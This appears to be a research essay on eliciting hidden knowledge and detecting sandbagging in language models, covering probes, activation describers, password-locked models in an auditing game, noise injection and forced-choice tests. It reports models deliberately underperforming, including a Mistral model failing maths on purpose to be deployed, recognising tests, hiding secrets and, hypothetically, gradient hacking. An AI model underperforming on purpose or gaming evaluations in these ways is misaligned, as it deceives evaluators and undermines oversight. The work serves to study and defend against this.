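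The researchers put about 1,700 questions to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, asking for spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the dataset's answer if it hadn't come up, and had another language model mark them all for correctness. The probe found more knowledge than any of three external scorers for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which is the difference between a K of 0.5 and 0.7, for example. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

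In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But in 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong one although none of the 1,000 samples contained it. Under stricter conditions, including that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%, the figure was still 7.2%. The model might produce some of these answers if sampled more, since an answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts on average will be missing from 37% of sets of 1,000. This makes little practical difference, because few users ask the same question 1,000 times.

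### Whether the scorer adds knowledge

Like any trained probe, this one might succeed because of what it learned in training rather than what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe and trained it on 2,000 other questions, after removing any that overlapped with the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no person in a training question was the answer to a test question. The training data therefore could not have taught the probe who makes the B58.

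The probe might still have learned something less useful than whether an answer is right, such as whether the model knows the subject. That would happen if most of the right answers in training came from questions the model knew and most of the wrong ones from questions it didn't. The training data therefore included one right and one wrong answer to each question, and only questions that the model normally answered correctly. Ranking answers to the same question also helps, because familiarity with the subject would tend to raise all their scores together.

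*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and that wrong answers based on strong associations can produce almost the same activations as right ones. "BMW" for "B58" seems to be that kind of error. The probe ranked it below both right answers, but it may have ranked other such errors too high.

The probe may also have learned partly to give higher scores to answers worded like dataset entries, because all the right answers used in training matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling. The answers that the researchers added to the test were also dataset entries, so this problem is most worrying for the 9% result. Adding wrong answers from the same dataset, such as the names of other manufacturers, would test for it. When the probe was used to select only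 among answers that the model had produced, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Selecting the answer with the highest output probability gave 22.3%. The probe therefore seems to detect something that the output probabilities miss, but this evidence is much more modest than the 40% gap.

The definition also compares the probe with *every* external scorer, but the experiment tried only three. On Llama, asking the model whether an answer was correct worked far better than the other two, which is why its gap is small. A better question might narrow the gap further.

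### Recall that depends on the prompt

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the right context would bring out much apparently hidden knowledge. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, or when asked about it right after that passage. They counted the fact as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

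GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A model that passed each test independently 90% of the time would count as storing 99% of the facts, which requires one success in two tests, but as knowing only 66%, which requires four in four. Real results are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the reported figures still don't directly measure lost knowledge.

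Other results in the paper are harder to explain that way. Reversed questions were harder for nearly all the models when they had to write the answer, but no harder when the answer appeared among four options. Reasoning also recovered 40–65% of the facts that models optimised for reasoning stored but failed to recall without it, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they didn't store. Recalling these facts requires no chain of deductions, so the reasoning probably helped the models find them.

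The failure often comes at the start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

This extractor supplies some information itself. A model that holds only the fact that the 1900 Olympics took place in a major city can produce "Paris" when given a "P". When the right token ranked outside the model's top thousand, its probability was below one in 1,000, so the cue supplied about 10 bits or more. The cue corrected under a third of those errors, compared with about two-thirds of errors where the right token ranked second to fifth.

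To test whether the models knew the answer or were only using its start as a hint, Sok and colleagues compared each right start with a wrong one that was about equally likely beforehand and began the same type of answer, such as "L" for London. A model that was only using the hint should continue both with equal confidence. The four models tested were more confident after the right start in 60–67% of cases, where chance is 50%. This preference was real but modest, and it was of little use without the answer key because the models were usually even more confident in their own wrong start.

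### Facts a model uses but denies knowing

In these experiments the models failed to produce facts that nobody had trained them to hide. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, by contrast, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while refusing to reveal it. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another gives advice that suits a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but says it can't tell the user's gender. The third follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple way of encoding text, without revealing the instruction.

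The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For instance, the gender model had to choose between two recommended levels of iron intake, one right for most women and the other for most men. A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from one exchange, sometimes with an extractor's output as well.

The table gives results for questions that asked for the secret directly, which the models usually refused to answer. The first two columns show the percentage of correct guesses. The third shows a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

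| What the auditor received | Secret word | User's gender | Encoded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1 | 50 | 13 |
| Words that the middle-layer activations favour | 4 | 66 | 21 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 3 | 58 | 52 |
| Descriptions of features found in the activations | 1 | 87 | 26 |
| Continuation of a reply that the auditor began | 4 | 95 | 96 |
| Continuation of a user message that the auditor began | 7 | 98 | 97 |

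The methods in the last two rows use only text. In the last, the model writes the *user's* side of the conversation, starting from words such as "Yes, my gender is:". Its secrecy training covered only the assistant's replies and may not have carried over to the user's role. The opening words don't contain the answer, and the gender results average over the female and male versions, so an opening that always led to "female" would score 50%. The 98% score must therefore come from what the model knows.

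Methods that read activations did worse partly because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, which may leave little in the activations to read. They did better on ordinary requests. When the auditor saw a hint about the secret word, it guessed correctly 42% of the time, and with the words most similar to the activations it reached 85%. Taking those words from the original, untrained model lowered its accuracy to 30%, so the improvement wasn't due to the method or the auditor alone.

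Small changes in wording had a large effect. On a separate set of questions, success rates for gender ranged from 45% to 88% across ten ways of beginning the reply. All ten scored 0% for the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language worked notably better.

These secrets were easier to find than a real one might be, since each came from a single round of fine-tuning and a longer conversation might have exposed it. An earlier draft of the paper also overestimated how well the activation methods worked on the secret-word model. The researchers hadn't mixed ordinary conversations into that model's training data, which left unusually clear traces of the secret in its activations.

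### Describing activations in words

A newer extraction method feeds a model's activations into a second language model, which describes them or answers questions about them. This is more flexible than a probe, because the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which property to look for. But the second model has its own knowledge. If the activations show that the prompt mentioned the United States, the second model can name the dollar as the currency whether or not the first model holds that fact.

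Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that earlier tests couldn't rule this out. On six sets of questions such as the one about currencies, a describer trained to read Llama's activations averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text.

They then fine-tuned a model on invented people with invented attributes, which the describer had not been trained on. Two methods of description scored zero on every attribute, even though the model had learned them. A more damaging result came from the reverse experiment, in which the describer had learned about the invented people and the model under study had not. The trained describer still gave the right attribute about 27% of the time, averaged over the six attributes, compared with 24% when both had learned them. Each attribute had at most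 ten possible values, so guessing accounts for part of both figures, but a faithful description of a model that has not learned about these people should not include details such as their favourite food.

Better training seems to help. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describers on about a million varied examples, including predicting the text before or after a set of activations. They then applied the describers to copies of the models that had since learned random facts about invented people. These facts were not in the describers' training data, so the describers could get them only from the activations. On the open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained describer. The attributes were ordinary foods and sports, which may be easier to name than invented ones.

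The same method scored 21% on the secret-word models of Cywiński and colleagues, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. It scored 59% on the encoded instruction, well below what the auditor achieved by beginning a user message. Its answers were also often wrong, with no indication of which ones were uncertain.

In a natural language autoencoder, one network turns an activation into an English description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the first network also works on lightly fine-tuned copies of the model it was trained on, so researchers can test it on facts that only the copy has learned.

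In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used these autoencoders to look for information that Qwen3-8B picks up from a text but can't report, such as a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues.

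The describer in that experiment began as a copy of Qwen, which makes outside knowledge less likely than in the earlier experiments but doesn't rule it out. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the original recipe begins by training the describer on summaries written by Claude, so the describer may have learned from Claude to notice a book's period. A good check would be to train an ordinary copy of Qwen on the same summaries and then show it the text.

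A false description can also be enough to rebuild an activation if it distinguishes that activation from others. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Lek, Xia and colleagues report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) that as training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also include more unsupported details.

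This matters because developers already use the method in audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions referred to a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. That may be a real discovery, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that an activation described as a belief that the model is being tested might only reflect an artificial-looking prompt, and the usual experiments would give the same results either way. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false statements by having another model reward claims it could verify and penalise those it could refute. However, that model can judge only claims that the text settles, and hidden knowledge is by definition not stated in the text.

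## Held back or newly learned: what a rise in score shows

Suppose a model scores 55% on a set of hard science questions, and 65% after an evaluator fine-tunes it on a single worked solution. She can use the 65% as her estimate of how capable the model could be if someone misused it. But to tell whether the model was holding back, she also needs to know whether a model that wasn't holding back would have improved just as much.

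Taylor and colleagues treat removing underperformance and detecting sandbagging as separate tasks. Removing underperformance only requires that no model ends up scoring below its ability, whatever the cause. Detecting sandbagging is harder because the evaluator must also identify the models that were doing their best.

### Five models and a blinded team

To see how well current methods do both, they ran an auditing game. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the models were made. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were 70-billion-parameter Llama models password-locked to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, and Oak on only one, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string of text on a computer.

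The three honest models were meant to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Maple occasionally switched to Chinese, Arabic or Greek in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with 300 extra layers that did nothing, so it was the size of a large model but only as capable as a small one. For comparison, the blue team had the small Llama itself, which it knew to be honest.

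The team had 160 working hours for the first phase, when it couldn't train the models, and 80 for the second, when it could. It estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for an honest model.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
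| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the team got one of the five models right, yet it was confident afterwards that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It got two right in the second phase. Calling all five honest would have got three right. Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, since the team suspected Oak most strongly on a reasoning test where Oak wasn't hiding anything.

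Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the 90% rule, so the figures overstate how sure the team was. With one team and five models, the game is too small to give a reliable error rate for any method, and is more useful for seeing how each one went wrong.

### Transcripts, prompts and probes

The blue team first read the models' answers, using other language models to help search for suspicious mistakes. This had worked in a practice round, where one sandbagging model made errors that looked deliberate, such as returning a table without its last row. Cedar, however, made the kind of errors a weaker model makes. One question asked it to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. With the password, it gave the right answer, 11. Without the password, it counted the trombones as one item and answered 8. The small Llama made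 a similar mistake and answered 6.

Models that were not holding back looked as if they were. An automated reader took Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a sign that it was aiming for 50%. The team was suspicious of Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, which is ordinary behaviour for a small model but looked odd in one with 73 billion parameters.

Prompting misled the team even more. The team tried sixteen additional instructions, including some that shouldn't help an honest model, such as psalms and orders to answer wrongly. They reasoned that a model whose score rose after reading a psalm was probably hiding some of its ability. But honest models sometimes improved after irrelevant text too, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than Yew or the small Llama. When Taylor and colleagues analysed the results after the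 game, they found no significant difference between cases with and without sandbagging. Prompting became informative only when they compared each model with the one the red team had started from, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

Deception probes did best in the first phase. The team trained them on statements the model made while pretending to be an honest or a dishonest person, then applied them to its test answers. Cedar's readings were high on many tests. But Baobab's double negatives also produced high readings, and Oak's probe didn't respond even when the team told Oak to underperform, so the team sensibly ignored that probe. The team couldn't tell which of the other readings to believe, so it gave little weight to the correct signal on Cedar.

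### What one demonstration did

In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on a single demonstration of a test. It hoped that one example would bring out a hidden skill without improving an honest model much. Each time, it chose a problem that Claude Opus 4 could solve and the model usually couldn't, then trained the model on Claude's solution up to 64 times. It kept whichever version scored highest on the test, which inflates all the gains somewhat. The team didn't have time to train Yew, or to train any model on the hacking exercises or the tic-tac-toe test.

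The next table gives some of the results, including those for Yew and for hacking, which Taylor and colleagues obtained after the game. The last column is the score of the model before the red team altered it.

| Model and test | Before (%) | After one demonstration (%) | With password (%) | Unaltered model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75 | 92 | 90 | 89 |
| Cedar, science | 37 | 54 | 45 | 49 |
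| Cedar, hacking | 31 | 59 | 58 | 56 |
| Oak, hacking | 28 | 64 | 41 | 56 |
| Baobab, science | 55 | 65 | – | 42 |
| Yew, science | 26 | 35 | – | 30 |
| Small Llama, reasoning | 61 | 71 | – | – |

Training on one demonstration recovered all the hidden performance of both sandbaggers and, on every test where they had underperformed, raised their scores above those they got with the password. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on demonstrations of the test itself before relying on a low score, without first trying to determine whether the model is sandbagging. That seems sensible where good demonstrations exist, but they may not exist for tasks like open-ended research.

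It was much less reliable as a way of detecting sandbagging. Baobab, the model from the start of this section, rose from 55% to 65%, which left the team 90% sure that it was sandbagging on the science questions. But the small Llama, which the team knew was honest, also gained 10 points on the reasoning test. Some of this is noise, since Yew and the small Llama perform exactly the same calculation yet scored 26% and 30% on the science questions before any training. But gains of around 10 points were too common to dismiss as noise, and Cedar gained only 17 points on the science questions.

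The team also hoped that the spread of an improvement would show whether a model had been holding back, but an honest model could improve broadly too. If training on one kind of problem removes a general habit of underperforming, scores should rise on other kinds, as Greenblatt and colleagues had found with their locked models. Cedar did improve across most of the tests, but one programming demonstration also raised the honest small Llama's reasoning score by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did. Oak, which hid only one skill, gained 7 points on reasoning after a reasoning demonstration and nothing on hacking.

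Taylor and colleagues think that a hacking demonstration, had there been time for one, would have convinced the team that Oak was sandbagging.

### A rise larger than the hidden skill

The demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. An auditor who attributed the demonstration's whole effect to held-back ability would have overestimated that ability nearly threefold.

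About 15 of the other 20 or so points only brought Oak back to where it had started, so the demonstration may not have taught it all of them. The unaltered model scored 56%, while Oak scored only 41% with the password. The red team's training had apparently damaged some of the skill or made it inaccessible even with the password.

The last 8 points took Oak above the unaltered model's ordinary score. The unaltered model also improved, from 57% to 63%, when Taylor and colleagues gave it a demonstration, so most of those points probably had nothing to do with hiding. A worked example shows how to use the tools and when to give up on an approach, which would help an honest model too. But there were only 78 exercises, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

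So the extractor did add something, but we can't tell how much from the password score alone. That score was supposed to be the reference for what the model could do, and here it was too low.

Tic-tac-toe is a much clearer case of teaching. The models had to win or draw against a program that always made the same reply in the same position, so a model could succeed every time by repeating the moves from a successful demonstration, whether or not it understood the game. When Taylor and colleagues later trained the models on one such game, Baobab rose from 28% to 98% and Maple from 5% to 59%, although both were honest. Cedar had been hiding its ability, since it scored 96% with the password, but it rose less than either honest model, from 59% to 100%.

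The demonstration gives the model very little information in this case. A player who moves first has at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 945 possible sequences of moves, so specifying one takes no more than about 10 bits. This is still teaching, because those 10 bits are a complete solution to the test, though it would look like elicitation if judged only by the size of the extractor. Testing against an opponent that varied its replies would have revealed the copying.

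The blue team had made a similar mistake in the first phase. When it put a successful game in Maple's prompt, Maple's success rate rose to 48%, and the team took the increase as strong evidence of sandbagging.

### Random changes to the weights

Random noise is attractive as an extractor because it can't give the model any of the answer, whereas a demonstration always might. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added small random numbers to a model's weights and checked whether its score improved.

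The argument is that random noise should make an honest model worse. A sandbagging model also has some mechanism that holds back its skills, and noise disturbs both the mechanism and the skills. If the mechanism is more fragile, some level of noise may break it while leaving most of the skill working, so the score rises before it falls.

For each model they tried about 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

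improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

A medium-sized Phi-3 model had a ratio of 10.3 when told to fail school science questions, compared with 1.03 when asked to do well. A model whose maths ability was locked behind a password averaged 5.0 without the password and never improved with it. The gap between underperforming and honest models was sometimes small. Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.18 on one test when told to underperform, and 1.14 on another when answering honestly.

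The ratio also makes the method look a little better than it is. A model that starts at 5% can improve tenfold, but one that starts at 90% can't get above a ratio of 1.11, however much the noise helps. Models that aren't holding back usually start higher, so they have less room to show the large increase that would be taken as a sign of hidden ability.

Their most realistic case was Mistral Large. Nobody told it to underperform, but while looking through some files it found a developer's note warning that a model that did too well at arithmetic would not be deployed. It then got 20 of 30 maths problems right and wrote in its reasoning that it was failing on purpose. Two noisy copies got all 30 right and didn't mention the note. The result is striking, but the test was small and these copies were the best of many. The noise may also have just made the model attend less to the note, and in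 that case adding noise would not help against a model that had learned to hold back in training.

Later results fit that worry. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (Roger, 2025) added noise to the activations, rather than the weights, of the maths model that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked. The noise made no difference when the model always gave its most likely answer. When the model sampled its answers, the best of 100 noise patterns helped slightly. The same approach worked clearly better on a model that had only been told to answer sums like a toddler. In the tests described earlier, other researchers also recovered little or nothing by adding noise to locked models.

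After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried noise on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.09 on the tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they weren't, which is a weak signal. The ratios correlated strongly (0.74) with how far the models had fallen below their unaltered versions, and the pattern was much the same with the password as without it. Noise seems to identify tasks on which a model could do better, whether or not anyone intended the shortfall.

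A more basic reason for doubt is Gan and Isola's finding that random changes to the weights often improve large, ordinary models. They concluded that hidden sandbagging couldn't explain this, mainly because the method also improved a base version of OLMo 3, whose training data and recipe are public and which nobody had trained to underperform. Their method is more aggressive than a noise test, since they tried thousands of changes, kept the 50 best and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. Still, their result contradicts the assumption that noise can't much improve a model that isn't sandbagging.

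Some of the noisy versions' gains did not reflect greater ability. On one set of school maths problems, the original model had already solved 19.0% of the questions but written the answers in a format the marking software rejected. The noisy versions correctly answered another 12.3% that the original had got wrong, perhaps partly because of the voting. An evaluator who saw only the total might suspect sandbagging or new learning, even though more than half of the newly credited answers came from better formatting.

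Changing the weights may not even be necessary. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the model unchanged and added a fixed random amount to the score of each possible output token, making some tokens more likely throughout the answer. With the same selection and voting, this recovered the gains. So noise can improve a score even when there was no concealing mechanism for it to break.

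### Scores too low for ignorance

The forced-choice test for faked memory loss avoids these problems by looking for a score that is too low, and it uses no extractor. In its simplest form, each question has two options, so someone who knows nothing should get about 50 out of 100 right. The chance of getting 30 or fewer right by guessing is about one in 25,000. Someone who knew 40 of the answers, deliberately got those questions wrong and guessed the other 60 would score 30 on average.

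A score below chance is hard to explain unless the test-taker is deliberately choosing wrong answers. But such scores are rare even among people who are exaggerating their symptoms, and clinicians usually combine several tests. Deliberate failure is even harder to detect this way when questions have more options. With ten options, guessing gives an average of 10 right answers out of 100, and a model would have to get every question wrong before its score was about as improbable by guessing as 30 out of 100 on two-option questions.

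*Below-Chance Blindness* tested three small models on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, enough to distinguish a score of 6% from the 10% expected by chance. When told to underperform, none of the models scored significantly below chance in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answers as before. Both could avoid right answers, though. When the prompt asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell from 54.6% to 2.4%. Apparently the instruction to "deliberately underperform" didn't lead them to use the strategy that the test is designed to catch.

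Llama-3-8B did follow the instruction, but by favoring options in the middle of the list: 32% of its answers were E and 26% were F. As a result, telling the model to do badly raised its accuracy by 33 points on physics questions where E was correct.

To test whether the wrong options at E and F were just unusually tempting in this set of questions, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options by a random number of places and asked again. Llama still preferred the same position, choosing E 51% of the time before the change and 50% after it, even though the text beside the letter was now different. With the options moved, it was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

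The evidence that Llama followed a fixed rule is weaker on individual questions. It kept the same letter on only 37% of them, short of the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as confirmation. A model that chose E half the time without looking at the options would be right on only half of the questions where E was correct. Llama was right on 72% of those, so what it knew was still affecting its answers. Its overall score fell from 38% to 22%, which is still twice what guessing would give, so anyone who saw only the total would have taken it for a weaker model answering as well as it could.

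Cacioli suggests checking how evenly a model spreads its answers across the answer positions. This check needs no access to the weights and would have caught Llama easily. But only one model produced the pattern, under a very explicit instruction, and nobody yet knows how often an honest model under pressure would do the same. A model like Cedar might well pass this check, since it has learned to copy a real weaker model and would presumably copy that model's spread of answers too.

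## What a failed extraction shows, and how much extractor power is fair

An extractor can fail to raise a model's score either because the model lacks the skill or because the extractor missed it. To judge which is more likely, an evaluator needs to know how often the extractor works on models that hide the skill. To interpret a success, she also needs to know how often the extractor raises the scores of models that never had the skill.

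### How failure and success change the odds

Suppose 1,000 models score badly on a dangerous task, and the skill is hidden in 200 of them and absent from the other 800. An extractor raises a model's score with probability s if the skill is hidden and with probability f if it is absent.

If s is 60% and f is 5%, the extractor fails on 80 of the hiding models and 760 of the others. After a failure, the chance that the model is hiding the skill falls from 20% to 80 in 840, or 9.5%. If s is 95%, the extractor fails on 10 hiding models, and the chance falls to 10 in 770, or 1.3%.

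When the extractor succeeds, f matters much more. If s is 95% and f is 5%, the extractor raises the scores of 190 hiding models and 40 others, so there is an 83% probability that a model whose score rises was hiding the skill. If f is 40%, it raises the scores of 320 others, and the probability falls to 37%.

| Hiding models raised (s) | Other models raised (f) | Chance of hiding after a failure | Chance of hiding after a success |
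|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 95% | 40% | 2.0% | 37% |

Strengthening an extractor, say by adding demonstrations or training for longer, usually raises both s and f, which moves the evaluator from the top row towards the bottom one. A failed extraction then becomes stronger evidence that the skill is absent, but a successful one becomes weaker evidence that the model already had it.

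More exactly, a success multiplies the odds of hiding by s/f, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). If the odds start at 1 to 4, with s at 95% and f at 5%, a success multiplies them by 19, giving 19 to 4, or a probability of 83%. An extractor that could teach the skill to any model would raise every score, so s/f would be 1 and a success would not change the odds. Success gradually becomes weaker evidence about the model as f approaches s, with no sharp cutoff at a particular extractor strength.

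A stronger extractor also doesn't always make a failure more convincing evidence that the model lacks the skill. With s at 96% and f at 40%, the chance that a model is hiding the skill after a failure would be 1.6%, slightly higher than in the middle row, because models that lack the skill would fail much less often.

An evaluator can get around the trade-off by using two extractors. If a weak one that teaches the model almost nothing raises the score, the model was probably hiding the skill. If even a strong one fails, the skill is probably absent. If only the strong one raises the score, the result is harder to interpret, and the evaluator has to compare it with the strong extractor's effect on a similar model that isn't hiding anything.

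The 20% is invented, and nobody knows the real share. If only 2% of the models hid the skill, a model on which the extractor in the middle row succeeded would have a 28% chance of hiding it, so most successes would be false alarms.

### The early case for fine-tuning

Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, asked what an evaluator must assume about a model to trust each kind of test. If she uses only prompts, she must assume that the model isn't gaming the test. Nothing penalises wrong answers, so a model that recognises the test can give any answer. *The limits of black box evaluations* describes an imaginary model that sends every test question to a separate part of itself, which returns exactly the answers that a model without the skill would give. For that model, s is zero however many questions the evaluator asks.

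Disguising the test doesn't reliably work. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model waits to see the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but an evaluator couldn't produce them. A sufficiently cautious model could treat every situation as a test until it saw evidence that no evaluator could fake.

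Recent models make this problem less hypothetical. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same Anthropic model, flagged a possible test in their output more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

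Fine-tuning on the task removes much of the model's freedom to choose its answers. Hubinger gives the example of splitting a set of questions about biological weapons at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the other. Each wrong answer in training changes the weights, so a habit of holding back should disappear. To resist, the model would have to influence how training changes it, which is known as gradient hacking. It might commit to failing badly whenever it noticed that its goals had changed, so that training would tend not to change them.

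Hubinger thought this would take very detailed knowledge of how training affects the model's workings. He expected that evaluators could trust the method until models were well beyond human ability, except perhaps where a model could edit its own weights or record its commitments in a database.

He was less confident about reward-based training, because a model can avoid ever producing the answers that would earn a reward. He proposed fine-tuning the model on weak human examples first, then switching to rewards. A model that can't identify which problems humans can demonstrate can't predict when holding back is safe. Greenblatt and colleagues later had some success with a similar sequence, starting from 16 mediocre answers.

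All this is a reason to trust failed extractions, but it doesn't make a successful one a sign of concealment. Hubinger describes his biological test as measuring whether a model can learn the necessary knowledge when trained to, so a model that had never held anything back could pass.

### When failure is evidence of absence

A failed extraction is good evidence that a skill is absent only if the same extractor has worked on models known to hide a comparable skill. A few successes aren't enough to establish the extractor's success rate, s. Taylor and colleagues fully restored both sandbagging models in their main auditing game with single demonstrations, but an extractor that worked only 22% of the time would succeed on both of two models about 5% of the time. By the same standard, 20 successes out of 20 would rule out any rate below 86%.

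The known cases should also resemble the real test. A single demonstration was often enough to unlock programming ability, while a multiple-choice exam required a few hundred. An evaluator who had tried her extractor only on programming could easily use too few demonstrations on an exam and wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

The training data have to be correct and come from the task being tested. Mediocre demonstrations often left locked models well short of their full ability. Taylor and colleagues found that they couldn't remove sandbagging by training models to stop refusing, or by training them on demonstrations of tasks where they weren't sandbagging. The finding about refusals matters because developers often test a version of a model that they have trained not to refuse.

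Sometimes an extraction fails because the training run is faulty, as when Greenblatt and colleagues struggled to get a standard reward-based method working. An evaluator can check for this by running the same code on something the model is known to be able to learn, and by confirming that its general ability hasn't suffered. A rising score during training isn't enough to show that the run worked. Jang and colleagues distinguish a model that avoids all high-scoring answers, so that its score stays flat, from one that improves for a while but steers the training towards a mediocre strategy. The second case would look like a successful run that had reached the limit of the model's ability.

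Even if all of that is in order, the model may hide the skill in a way nobody has tested. Suppose the extractor works on 95% of models that use familiar kinds of hiding, but never works on the 50 of the 200 hiding models that use another kind. The chance that a model is hiding the skill after a failed extraction is then 7.0% instead of 1.3%. Perfecting the extractor on the familiar kinds would lower that chance only to 6.2%, because those 50 models would still be among the 810 failures.

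Repeated attempts don't help with those 50 models either. If s is 60% and f is 5%, three independent failures would reduce the chance of hiding from 20% to 1.8%. But if all three failed for the same reason, the second and third add almost no evidence, so trying different methods is better than repeating one. Even then, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some programs contain information that no efficient extractor can recover, so no set of methods will find everything.

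### The objection from artificial cases

The figures of 50 and 200 models are both invented, and the real share of untested hiding could be much larger. Most estimates of s come from models that researchers deliberately made to hide something. Redwood Research raises the same doubt about audits for dangerous goals. These audits have often gone well on model organisms, but it's unclear how well those results apply to real models.

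The bias could go in either direction. Password locks may be unusually easy to undo. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models could do it without planning to in their written reasoning, where a monitor might have noticed.

In reply, *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a language model has a lot of control over what it writes, but that training changes the weights without going through the model's reasoning. If the training and test questions come from the same source, even a scheming model should find it hard to do well on one set and badly on the other.

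This argument is fairly persuasive for supervised fine-tuning. It is less persuasive for reward-based training, where the model learns from answers it writes itself. Jang and colleagues' models resisted reward-based training on both biology and AI research tasks.

Researchers can also test extractors on kinds of hiding that the extractors weren't designed for. Fine-tuning largely failed on one set of circuit-broken models but did much better on unlearned ones. Unlearned models are useful to include because developers might use unlearning in practice, not just to create test cases, but these models don't actively resist extraction.

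Developers may argue instead that current models couldn't hide their abilities well enough to matter. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But a model could also underperform on tests of covert ability. Anthropic's February report had a section on whether sandbagging could distort the company's assessment of what its models can do, and the August report lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

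Independent work by Jang and colleagues found that leading models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training. They did so more often when they found that information in their environment than when the instructions contained it. The models were limited more by a weak tendency to act on such plans than by an inability to make them. This is only moderately reassuring, because the next model may have a stronger tendency.

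### What makes an extractor fair

Fine-tuning may give a model a skill it never had, which can make it seem like an unfair test. Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator wants to show, and each claim needs its own control, a comparison that would expose a mistake.

| Claim | What the extractor may do | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can't get dangerous help by prompting | Anything customers could type | A model with a known but unusual prompt that unlocks the skill, to see whether the search finds it |
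| Publishing the weights won't help attackers much | Anything attackers could afford, including teaching | The same training applied to models they already have |
| The model lacks the skill | Anything up to and including heavy training | A model known to hide a comparable skill |
| The model is concealing the skill | Anything that doesn't supply the skill | A similar model that isn't concealing anything |
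| The model knows a fact | Anything that doesn't supply the fact | A model that never learned it |

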